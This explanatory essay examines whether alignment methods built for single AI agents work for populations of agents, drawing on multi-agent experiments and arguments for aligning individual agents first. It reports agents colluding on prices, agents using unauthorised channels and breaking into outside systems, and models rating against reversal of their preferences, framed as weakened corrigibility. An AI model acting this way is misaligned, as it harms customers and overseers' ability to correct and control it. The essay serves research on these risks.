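# Whether alignment methods made for one AI agent work for populations of AI systems

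## What alignment methods act on, and what a population of AI systems is

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users want. Most of its methods deal with one system at a time. Developers train a model, test it, release it and monitor its behavior. Increasingly, that system is an agent, which chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In 2026 an agent is usually a language model that has been given a task and tools, such as a web browser or a command line.

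Suppose a shop has such an agent set its prices. The agent follows the owner's instructions and stops when told to. Then a thousand competing shops do the same. Each agent still obeys its owner, but the agents react to one another's prices within seconds, many of them run on the same underlying model, and owners replace the agents that earn too little with copies of the ones that earn more. The prices customers pay result from all of this together, and no owner or agent chose them. A thousand coding agents working on one codebase would raise the same difficulty. Researchers disagree about whether the methods that keep one agent aligned also work for a thousand, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

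### Aligned to what

There is no universally accepted definition of alignment, as Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in their survey *AI Alignment*. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) trace much of the confusion to authors differing, often without noticing, on which thing has to match a target and what that target is.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) discusses several possible targets for alignment. An agent could act on a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences shown by the person's behaviour, the person's interests, or a set of moral values. These targets can require different behaviour. For example, the designers of an agent for the racing game CoastRunners wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it for its score, and it learned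 to circle collecting points without ever finishing.

Gabriel compares these targets mainly for one person with one agent. With several people, there may be no single target. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine agents that organise medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents can therefore conflict even if each one is perfectly faithful to the party it represents.

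In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines alignment narrowly. An AI system is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what their boss wants. An assistant who buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges is still aligned if they thought the boss liked apples. The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill, so an aligned system can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a bad side effect.

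Motives are hard to observe in a language model, so experimenters often measure behaviour against a written specification instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts any departure from that document as misaligned, and says it does not try to measure whether behaviour is ethical in a broader sense. This approach captures less than a study of motives or ethics would, but other people can check its results against the document.

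Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that outcomes alone can't establish misalignment, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. The alignment target has to be set beforehand, or people can call almost any harm "unintended" once it has happened. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later did great damage, judging by consequences would mean classifying the inventor as misaligned in retrospect, even though it had done what its users wanted.

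Many researchers use the word "alignment" more broadly. In one tradition that Jha and colleagues describe, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, can then count as misaligned because it polarises its audience. Such harms are a reasonable concern, but this definition causes a problem when studying groups of agents. If every harmful result of a group shows that its members were misaligned, then aligned members make a harmless group by definition, and no experiment can test whether they do. On a narrower definition, whether alignment composes (whether aligned agents always make an aligned group) is a factual question.

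Even then, the answer can depend on the target. If the thousand pricing agents all keep their prices high, none of them has failed to follow the instruction "maximise profit", but perhaps all of them have violated a specification that forbids price-fixing. So a claim that aligned agents produced a bad result means little unless its author says what the agents were aligned with.

### The methods and their objects

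Training on human feedback is the most familiar agent-focused method. Usually, people compare pairs of a model's answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people like, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second rates highly. This changes the first model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The people making the comparisons see only these pairs of answers and never observe a group of agents at work.

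Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human judgement with a written list of principles. An AI model judges answers against these principles, and its judgements supply the training signal. This method also acts on the weights. With either method, the developer has a limited number of examples or principles and has to hope that the model extends them sensibly to situations not covered in training, presumably including those with many other agents.

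Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let authorised people correct it or shut it down. It is more a property that developers try to instil through training and design than a technique. It concerns how a single agent behaves when its overseers change its task, retrain it or switch it off.

Before releasing a model, developers evaluate it by giving it test questions and simulated tasks and recording, for instance, whether it refuses dangerous requests or tries to deceive the tester. These evaluations examine a sample of behaviour, nearly always from a system on its own. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, complain that developers build and test their systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact with each other.

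After release, people or other AI models monitor the working system by inspecting its prompts, outputs and actions, either before or after an action is carried out. OpenAI has described on its alignment blog how it uses AI judges to search conversations for signs of trouble, such as a user who grows increasingly upset without reporting an error. This kind of monitor examines a single conversation, while others follow one agent's sequence of actions.

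Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and the patterns of activity that an input sets off, to try to work out what the model represents and what goals it has. They study a single network, and Hammond and colleagues suspect that their techniques may not transfer easily to a goal that a group has but none of its members has alone.

None of these methods was designed to act on a population, and Shen and colleagues say that most safety research still considers only individual models. But the line between individual models and populations is blurry, since an AI judge and the model whose conversations it reads already form a system of two. Hammond and colleagues point out that a growing number of safety proposals rely on several AI systems, without much discussion of that reliance.

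### Instances, lineages and populations

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context (the instructions and text it has received). Copying software costs very little, so a developer can spread the huge cost of training over many instances, which Hammond and colleagues put in the millions. Instances of the same model share their weights but differ in their context and sometimes in their scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools.

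When those are the same, agents tend to behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

A lineage is a model, its copies, and the successors that developers train from it. Lineages matter for alignment because both faults and good habits can pass from one generation of models to the next. Christiano lists ways an aligned system may still go wrong, including building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

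A population is many instances or models that interact, compete or multiply at different rates. It can be a single lineage, as when one company runs ten thousand copies of its own model. It can also mix models from several developers, which affects how it can be corrected. A developer that retrains a model can replace every copy it controls with the improved version, but not a rival's agents or copies of its own older models that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

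### Interaction, selection and emergence

Discussions of AI populations often run these three together, and they can occur separately.

Interaction means that agents affect one another. Anthropic's report gives an example using a Bertrand pricing game, which models a market where sellers offer the same good and each sets a price. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. Between three and eight agents played the game, all with the same wholesale price and each maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel they still colluded, using the public price list to match one another's prices to the penny.

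A fixed handful of agents produced the result by responding to each other. Between rounds, successful sellers were not copied and unsuccessful ones were not replaced by copies of their rivals. This was a small game among similar models, so we can't use it to estimate how often pricing agents would collude in a real market. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave in more varied ways, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claudes. But the game does show that interaction between agents can cause problems without evolution.

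Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants leave more copies, or stay in use longer, than others. An experimenter could add selection to the pricing game by replacing the least profitable sellers with copies of the most profitable every ten rounds. If some sellers colluded more readily than others and earned more by it, collusion would become more common even though no individual seller had changed its behavior. As in biology, a variant's fitness is the rate at which it spreads or survives, regardless of its quality or intentions.

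Hammond and colleagues use "selection pressures" more broadly, to include gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step during training. But they liken gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and reserve the comparison with evolution for the choices that developers, customers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. Those choices change the make-up of a population. Hammond and colleagues warn against equating selection with competition, because agents may compete fiercely in a setting where nothing can adapt, as sellers do in an unchanging market. Selection can also happen without interaction, as when a company tests ten versions of a model separately and releases the one that users rate highest.

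A pattern is emergent when a group shows it but its members individually do not, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergence from mere accumulation, which is useful with AI agents because so many of them are alike. The 18 identical branch names were a surprise, but they look like one habit repeated 18 times, which someone could probably have found by running a single agent often enough. The agreed minimum price is a better candidate for emergence, since a lone seller has nobody to agree with. Neither example comes close to a group that pursues goals of its own. As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such collective agency among agents built on language models, and they called their own discussion of it speculative.

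### How common groups of agents are

In the same report, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as "still relatively rare", and often confined to tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. By April 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote that companies were increasingly deploying multi-agent systems in research tools, software engineering, data analytics and customer service. Most of these systems are teams whose members have roles and work for one operator towards a common goal. Systems in which agents meet as independent peers are less developed. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that true multi-agent systems were in their infancy. It said its models work well with other agents that they can treat as tools, but have trouble when the others are long-lived equals with their own goals. Even a group inside one company can fail seriously. OpenAI reported that month that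 its agents had communicated through unauthorised channels and broken into outside systems.

Much of the argument is about populations that don't exist yet, and researchers have three different expectations about them. Some want to align the individual agent first, because nobody can yet make even one very capable system reliably try to do what its operator wants. They doubt that a group of systems without that property could go well. Others expect selection among AI systems to matter most, with the variants that spread best taking over regardless of what their developers trained them to want. Still others think the main danger is interaction, and fear that agents which each do as their owners ask will jointly cause an outcome that none of the owners would have chosen.

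## How agent-based models and population models differ

People who hold these three expectations often have different models in mind, and two similar terms make this harder to notice. Modelling an AI system as an agent means treating that one system as having a goal and asking what it would do to reach it. Agent-based modelling is a simulation method, long used in the social sciences, in which a computer tracks many individuals as they react to each other, and those individuals may have no real goals. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic example by the economist Thomas Schelling. He showed that households with only mild preferences about their neighbours can produce strongly segregated neighbourhoods, even though each household follows a simple rule about when to move and none is trying to segregate the city.

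A population model consists of equations for the shares or averages of a population and does not represent individuals.

### Three descriptions of one market

In the earlier example of a thousand shops with pricing agents, someone describing a single agent starts with its goal (profit), its options (the prices it can set) and what it knows (the prices its rivals have posted). From these, they can work out what the agent would do even in untested situations, such as whether it would resist being switched off if that cost it profit. But they treat the other 999 shops as part of the environment, which hides how those shops would respond to the agent and how the mix of agents in the market changes as owners replace their agents.

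An agent-based model needs a rule for how each agent responds, a list of who can observe whom, and a starting state. With AI agents, the researcher can use the language model itself as the rule. Each run produces one possible history, and the researcher can then change a single feature and run the model again. In a simulated market, for example, they can hide rivals' prices and see whether the shops still collude. Joshua Epstein, one of the founders of the method, held that nobody has explained an emergent pattern until they have produced it in a simulation.

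But reproducing a pattern doesn't show that a simulation's rules are right, because different rules might produce the same pattern. According to Pierucci and colleagues, validation remains the central problem for these simulations, and language models may make it worse because their workings are opaque and their answers are partly random.

A population model of the market starts from the share of shops that use each variant of the pricing agent and the rate at which owners copy each variant. It can show where the market is heading, how fast, and at what point a small change in those rates would lead to a different outcome. It also takes far less computation. If 50 agents each hold one of two opinions, there are about a million billion possible arrangements, while a population model may track a single number. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) gives this as its reason for using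 averages to describe a network of language models. However, a population model doesn't show why owners copy one variant more than another, or which shops affected which others.

### The replicator equation

The simplest population model of selection is the replicator equation. Suppose some of the pricing agents, variant A, follow a rule against price-fixing, and the rest, variant B, ignore the rule when that pays. Let p be the share of A, and let fA and fB be the fitness of the two variants, the rates at which owners keep or copy them. Then

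dp/dt = p(1 − p)(fA − fB)

The left side is the rate at which A's share changes. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the variants are equally common and close to zero when either is rare, so change starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows down again.

Suppose that A's fitness is lower by 0.05 per generation, where a generation is one round of owners deciding which agents to keep and copy. Variant A starts with 99% of the market. In the first generation it loses about a twentieth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. After 50 generations it still has 89%. It falls to half after 92, by which time it is losing 1.25 points per generation, and reaches 1% after about 184. (The odds of A against B shrink at a constant rate of 0.05. They have to go from 99 to 1 down to 1 to 99, which takes ln(99²)/0.05 generations.)

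No agent in this example aims to spread price-fixing, and any A agent tested in generation 184 would behave the same way as one tested at the start.

The 0.05 is invented, though, and nothing in the equation shows where such a number would come from or whether it would stay constant. If regulators began to catch and fine price-fixers, the difference could shrink or change sign. Breaking the rule might also be most profitable while most other shops still follow it, in which case fitness would depend on p. Modellers can add such effects to the equation, or use more general accounts of selection such as the Price equation, but they have to know about the effects first.

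### What following individuals adds

An agent-based model of the same market would give different results even with the same assumptions about fitness. Suppose owners replace one randomly chosen agent at a time with a copy of another, which they pick with probability proportional to its fitness. In a market of 100 agents with a single rule-breaker whose fitness is 5% higher, the rule-breaker's line dies out about 95% of the time, often because its owner happens to replace it before anyone copies it. The replicator equation treats p as a continuous quantity, so with the same figures the rule-breakers always take over. If the market instead has 10,000 agents, of which 100 are rule-breakers, their share is still 1%, but chance matters much less in the larger population and they take over in more than 99% of runs.

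The simulation can also include a network. If owners copy only shops they know about, price-fixing could take over one town and never reach the next. Agents can also have memories, and treat a rival differently if it undercut them last week.

Individual learning makes a bigger difference. In the replicator equation a variant's behaviour is fixed, whereas a language-model agent can change what it does after reading what its rivals do. If A agents learn from B agents that price-fixing pays, A behaviour can disappear without owners copying or replacing any agents. Someone who tracks only the share of shops that follow the rule could see the same falling curve whether owners are replacing agents or agents are learning. Owners would have to change how they choose agents to stop the first, and what the agents see to stop the second.

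### A study that used both methods

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulates each language-model agent in a group individually and also derives an equation for the population, so the two can be checked against each other.

Each group consisted of 50 copies of the same model, and each copy supported one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At every step the program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt did not include its own current opinion. Nobody told the agents to agree with each other or rewarded them for it. The experiment used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as cats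 and dogs.

They described the state of a group by m, the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. So m is 0 when the group is evenly split, 0.2 when it is split 60 to 40, and 1 when everyone supports the first opinion.

When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first opinion. When 70% of the agents started on the second opinion, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% started there, nearly all runs stayed there. But with renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups ended up supporting renewable energy whatever their starting point, and groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on their initial majority opinion even for the gender pair.

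To find out why, De Marzo and colleagues measured how a single agent's answer depended on the state of the group. Nearly all combinations of model and opinion pair fitted the same curve:

P(m) = ½(tanh[b(m + h)] + 1)

Here P(m) is the probability that the agent picks the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number b measures conformity, or how sharply the agent's answers follow the majority. At b = 0 the agent answers at random. The number h measures the agent's bias towards the first opinion. The agent is equally likely to give either answer when m = −h, so a 55 to 45 majority for the other opinion cancels a bias of h = 0.1, and a 70 to 30 majority cancels a bias of h = 0.4.

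The step from one agent to the group is short. On average, a group stops changing when the share that supports the first opinion equals the probability that the next agent will pick it. That share is (1 + m)/2, and setting it equal to P(m) gives

m = tanh[b(m + h)]

This is a mean-field equation, meaning each individual responds to the group's average rather than to particular others. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with an outside magnetic field.

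At b = 2 and h = 0.1 the equation has three solutions. At m ≈ 0.97, almost all the agents support the opinion they are biased towards. At m ≈ −0.93, about 96% support the opposite opinion, although all of them are biased against it. The third solution, m ≈ −0.20, is a tipping point. If fewer than about 60% of the agents start with the disfavoured opinion, the group tends to return to the favoured one. If more do, support for the disfavoured opinion tends to rise to 96%. Physicists call this second solution metastable. A finite group can still leave it through a run of unlikely answers, but the expected wait grows very steeply with the size of the group.

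If the bias is 0.4 instead, only one solution remains, with almost everyone on the favoured side. Somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, the trap and the tipping point must have met and disappeared. At that value of h the two sides of the equation are equal and also have the same slope, and working this out gives the threshold

hc = √(1 − 1/b) − artanh(√(1 − 1/b))/b

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For b = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A group whose agents have a bias of 0.1 can therefore get stuck on the wrong side, and a group with a bias of 0.4 cannot. If b is 1 or less, the agents conform too weakly to get stuck at all.

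By this test, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The paper plots the other six models without giving percentages, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had fewer such pairs. De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable. Their evidence is fairly weak, because the larger model conformed more in all three families they compared, but the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5.

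These percentages come from fitted curves, so the researchers also checked whether real groups got stuck. For each model they chose 20 opinion pairs at random and ran ten simulations of each, with about 95% of the agents starting on the disfavoured side. Groups below the threshold tended to stay where they were, and groups above it recovered. This is good evidence that the equation describes these groups, although the experiment suited it unusually well because each agent in effect saw the same average that the equation uses.

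The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. With 35 stubborn agents on the side of biological sex classification, the 50 Gemma agents switched to that side and stayed there after the 35 had left. In a similar test on energy, the group went back to renewable energy after the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them. The researchers also raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents in steps. The group flipped at a different number on the way up than on the way down, and both were roughly where the equation predicted. Two groups with identical members could therefore hold opposite opinions because of what had happened to them earlier. However, the researchers allowed only 50 update steps at each level. If a step is one agent's answer, as elsewhere in the paper, that is about one answer per agent, and part of the gap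 between the two flipping points may be a delay in the group's response. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to flip it.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents provides no guarantee of collective safety. Their experiment doesn't quite support this, because it counts a group as aligned if it holds the opinion that its agents lean towards by default, and no developer had chosen gender self-identification, or cats, as a target. The bias h also comes from prompts that list other agents' opinions, so it doesn't measure what an agent would answer on its own. The study does establish that a group can remain for a long time in a state that all its members are biased against, and that one can estimate in advance when this will happen. The estimate depends on the prompt's wording, however. Across the five versions the researchers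 tried, the S-shaped curve remained, but b and h shifted enough that some pairs could cross the threshold.

### When the population equation misleads

The agents in that study had no memory, and every agent saw every other. Other experiments have relaxed both conditions.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents play a naming game in which two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word for every possible memory, which let them simulate very large groups without querying the model each time.

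With five remembered meetings there are 1,365 possible memories, so the population equation has to follow the share of agents with each of them instead of a single number m. The equation still works if the group is large enough, but in small groups chance decides many of the runs. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", for instance, settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Above that size, the simulations matched the equation, even for two word pairs on which large Llama groups never agreed. Individual agents' preferences predicted the group's choice less well. A Llama agent with an empty memory leaned towards "straight" over "gay", yet groups of six or more came to favour "gay".

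So neither memory nor chance rules out a population equation, and chance matters less as the population grows. Networks are a bigger problem. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same four models and game, but let each agent meet only its neighbours in a network of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. For 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. But with GPT-4o and the pair "she" and "he", "she" won every run among 10,000 agents that could all meet each other, while "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed neighbours. With 100,000 agents and four neighbours, "he" won every run, so a larger population increased the error from ignoring the network.

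The likely cause is that agents with fixed neighbours keep meeting the same partners, so their memories become similar. A mean-field equation treats every partner as a random draw from the whole population. Passaro and colleagues tested this on "young" and "old", one of the pairs that large Llama groups could not agree on. The groups always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours, and never agreed when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting.

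The network also affects tipping points. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that estimates of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention among humans vary widely, from about 25% in controlled experiments to as little as 0.3% in some real-world studies. Passaro and colleagues found that the minority's position in the network can matter as much as its size. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median minority needed was 3% of all agents if it occupied the hubs, 16% if its members were scattered at random, and 35% if they were in the least connected positions. A model in which everyone meets everyone can't show this, because all positions in it are the same. For most of the language models, even a randomly placed minority could be smaller on a network. Overturning the word that Phi-4 agents favoured took 29% of the population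 when everyone could meet, and 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama's favoured words, the minority had to be larger on a network. De Marzo and colleagues calculated tipping points only for groups in which everyone sees everyone, so their figures could be too high or too low for the same agents on a network.

A population equation can predict behavior on some networks if the researcher uses the right measure of how agents respond to their contacts. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post and asked whether they would share it too. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share almost never did so. An agent that saw the same fraction share, 20 of its 100 contacts, did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The equation's predictions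 were badly wrong when the researchers applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. When they expressed that response in terms of the fraction of contacts who had shared, the equation predicted that even the smallest group of first sharers would set off a cascade across the network. When they expressed it in terms of the number of contacts who had shared, the equation predicted that the post would hardly spread.

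Baumann and Starnini then measured the response separately for each number of contacts and used a mean-field equation that groups agents by how many contacts they have. This closely reproduced the full simulations, including their tipping points. It took about two million queries per post, for one small model with no memory, on artificial networks. Baumann and Starnini warn that memory would make an agent's successive decisions depend on each other, so their formula would no longer hold as it stands. Their result also suggests caution about the values of b and h from groups of 50. When De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500, conformity stayed level or rose and bias tended to fall.

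An equation can also fail because it assumes the wrong rule for individuals. In the classical model of how opinions spread, each person moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours' opinions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this rule on eight models with between half a billion and nine billion parameters, comparing each model's stated probability that a claim was true before and after it read another agent's view. An average must lie between the two views, but the models' new estimates often fell outside that range and sometimes moved away from the other agent's view. Many exchanges also added a small drift. An upward drift of one percentage point per round would take a group from 30% belief to near certainty in 70 rounds, and a group that started lower would only take longer. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements,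 four of the eight models produced groups that became confident of false claims, and the network's connectivity explained almost none of the outcome.

Dhayalkar's results are closer to those of Passaro and colleagues than Dhayalkar's title suggests. Dhayalkar studies where a drifting belief ends up, and in most of Passaro's cases, too, the network did not change which word won. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), which mainly used Gemini, also found that agents did not follow the averaging rule and that biases from training strongly influenced their final opinion, while better-connected groups agreed faster. It seems that the agents' biases usually determine where a group ends up and the network mostly determines how quickly it gets there. The GPT-4o reversals are an exception, and testing the agents in a fully mixed group would have missed them.

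The direction of memory's effect can also depend on network structure. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times with 16 agents on eight networks. Longer memory made decentralised groups settle more slowly and centralised groups settle faster. The centralised groups settled with several rival words still in use.

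## The case for aligning the individual agent first

In the experiments described so far, agents picked words, opinions and prices, and little depended on any one agent's goals. Proponents of aligning the individual agent first are thinking of much more capable systems, which could run a company or a laboratory for months without help. The best known are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014); Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025); and Christiano, whose narrow definition of alignment covers only what a system is trying to do.

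The case for aligning the individual agent first has four parts. First, training for capability tends to produce agents with goals. Second, one such agent, or one coordinated group, may get so far ahead that the rest of the population stops mattering. Third, even if none gets that far ahead, rules for the population won't constrain members that are misaligned and clever enough to evade them. Fourth, if the members are aligned, they will help people deal with the problems that the population causes. Someone who doubts that a single AI will ever dominate can still accept the other three parts.

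### From capability to goals

Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that the ability to finish long, difficult tasks, which customers pay for, comes with goal-directed behaviour. Too much can go wrong during such a task for anyone to write out the steps in advance, so a system will succeed only if it finds a new route to the same result after each setback. A system that does this reliably behaves as though it wants the result, whatever goes on inside it. If developers keep training for success on longer tasks, they should get more of this behaviour.

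Bostrom adds that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An agent trying to maximise a shop's profit can't do that if someone switches it off. An agent's final goal may also differ from the one its developers intended, because training rewards results, and several goals can lead to the same results. For example, an agent that serves its owner and an agent that seeks its owner's approval would look alike in most tests.

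Ali Minai, an engineer who starts from biology, reaches a similar view of agency. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he argues that even a robot waiter has to set its own sub-goals, or it would need constant instruction. But he concludes that nobody can completely align such an agent, even in principle. He thinks the best we can hope for is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as with well-behaved people and trained animals.

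Soares's argument is weakest where he moves from an agent's persistence within a task to a goal that outlasts the task. A coding agent that tries nine ways to fix a bug has wanted something, in his sense, but only for an afternoon, and his argument about staying in operation requires goals that last much longer. The discussion of his essay includes the concession that language models don't seem to have preferences that are coherent over time unless someone uses a prompt or scaffold to try to give them some.

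### Whether models have stable preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, and the largest models did so in less than 1%. The researchers also fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical value:

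P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

The left side is the probability that the model picks x over y. On the right, μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ measures how much that value varies between answers, and Φ (the normal distribution function) converts the scaled difference between the two averages into a probability. A scaled difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of one gives 84%. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted choices the researchers had left out of the fitting.

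Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Developers probably didn't intend some of the models' values. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of lower corrigibility, though they add that it doesn't show present models resisting correction.

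All of these were answers to hypothetical questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, they chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models, which also had stronger and more consistent preferences in the study as a whole. Wang and colleagues think that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. That fits the claim that training can leave a system with preferences nobody chose, though an aversion to tedious work is very different from a plan for the future.

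Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences motivate models. They first repeated the utility measurements on seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges, which could not see the promised outcome, preferred entries written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

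Entries written after an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models weren't already doing their best. The models also responded to some consequences. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached, probably because training had taught the models to avoid such causes. But a model's own ranking had no measurable effect on the work when it was the only difference.

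Models' choices can also depend heavily on wording. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), replacing a prompt with a logically equivalent one raised the share of answers choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. Mazeika and colleagues average over different orderings of the options, which removes some of this variation before they test for coherence. There is some evidence that choices with consequences are a better guide to models' behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than stated preferences do.

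Current models have fairly stable tendencies to choose some things over others, and these tendencies are stronger in more capable models. But none of these studies shows a model pursuing the same goal across many tasks.

### How models fail on longer tasks

If capable systems become single-minded, their mistakes should look single-minded too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by separating consistent errors from scattered ones. Suppose the right price for an item is $10. An agent that always charges $12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. An agent that charges $8 half the time and $12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Since

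error = bias² + variance

both have an error of 4. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues ran models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, at least 30 times per question. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were more scattered than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions than smaller ones did, but their errors on the hardest questions were about as scattered or slightly more so. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

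In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objects that this measure is only a ratio, so a model that almost never errs counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. He also thinks most of the experiments show coherence staying level or rising with model size. In the comments, one of the researchers apologised for sloppy writing in the paper's blog post and agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word. But the researcher defended the finding about longer tasks, and expects smarter models to get better at reaching the targets they were trained on. On this account, the experiments are about the failures that remain, and random failures are better than consistent ones because copies of the model won't all fail in the same direction.

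*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for the pattern in the longer attempts. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and provide little evidence about the models.

Bias and variance affect populations differently. If a thousand shops use the agent with random errors, their average price will be close to $10, but if they all use the biased agent, every customer overpays by $2. In one of the experiments, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. However, averaging doesn't help with irreversible actions. If an agent randomly deletes a customer database, the other agents' actions don't cancel out the damage.

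The study is also weaker evidence against the agent-first view than it appears. Its main tasks had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate if developers trained very capable models on badly specified goals. Yudkowsky and Soares fear something similar, and work to prevent it would target individual models. The main language models tested are also more than a year old.

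### Drexler's objection

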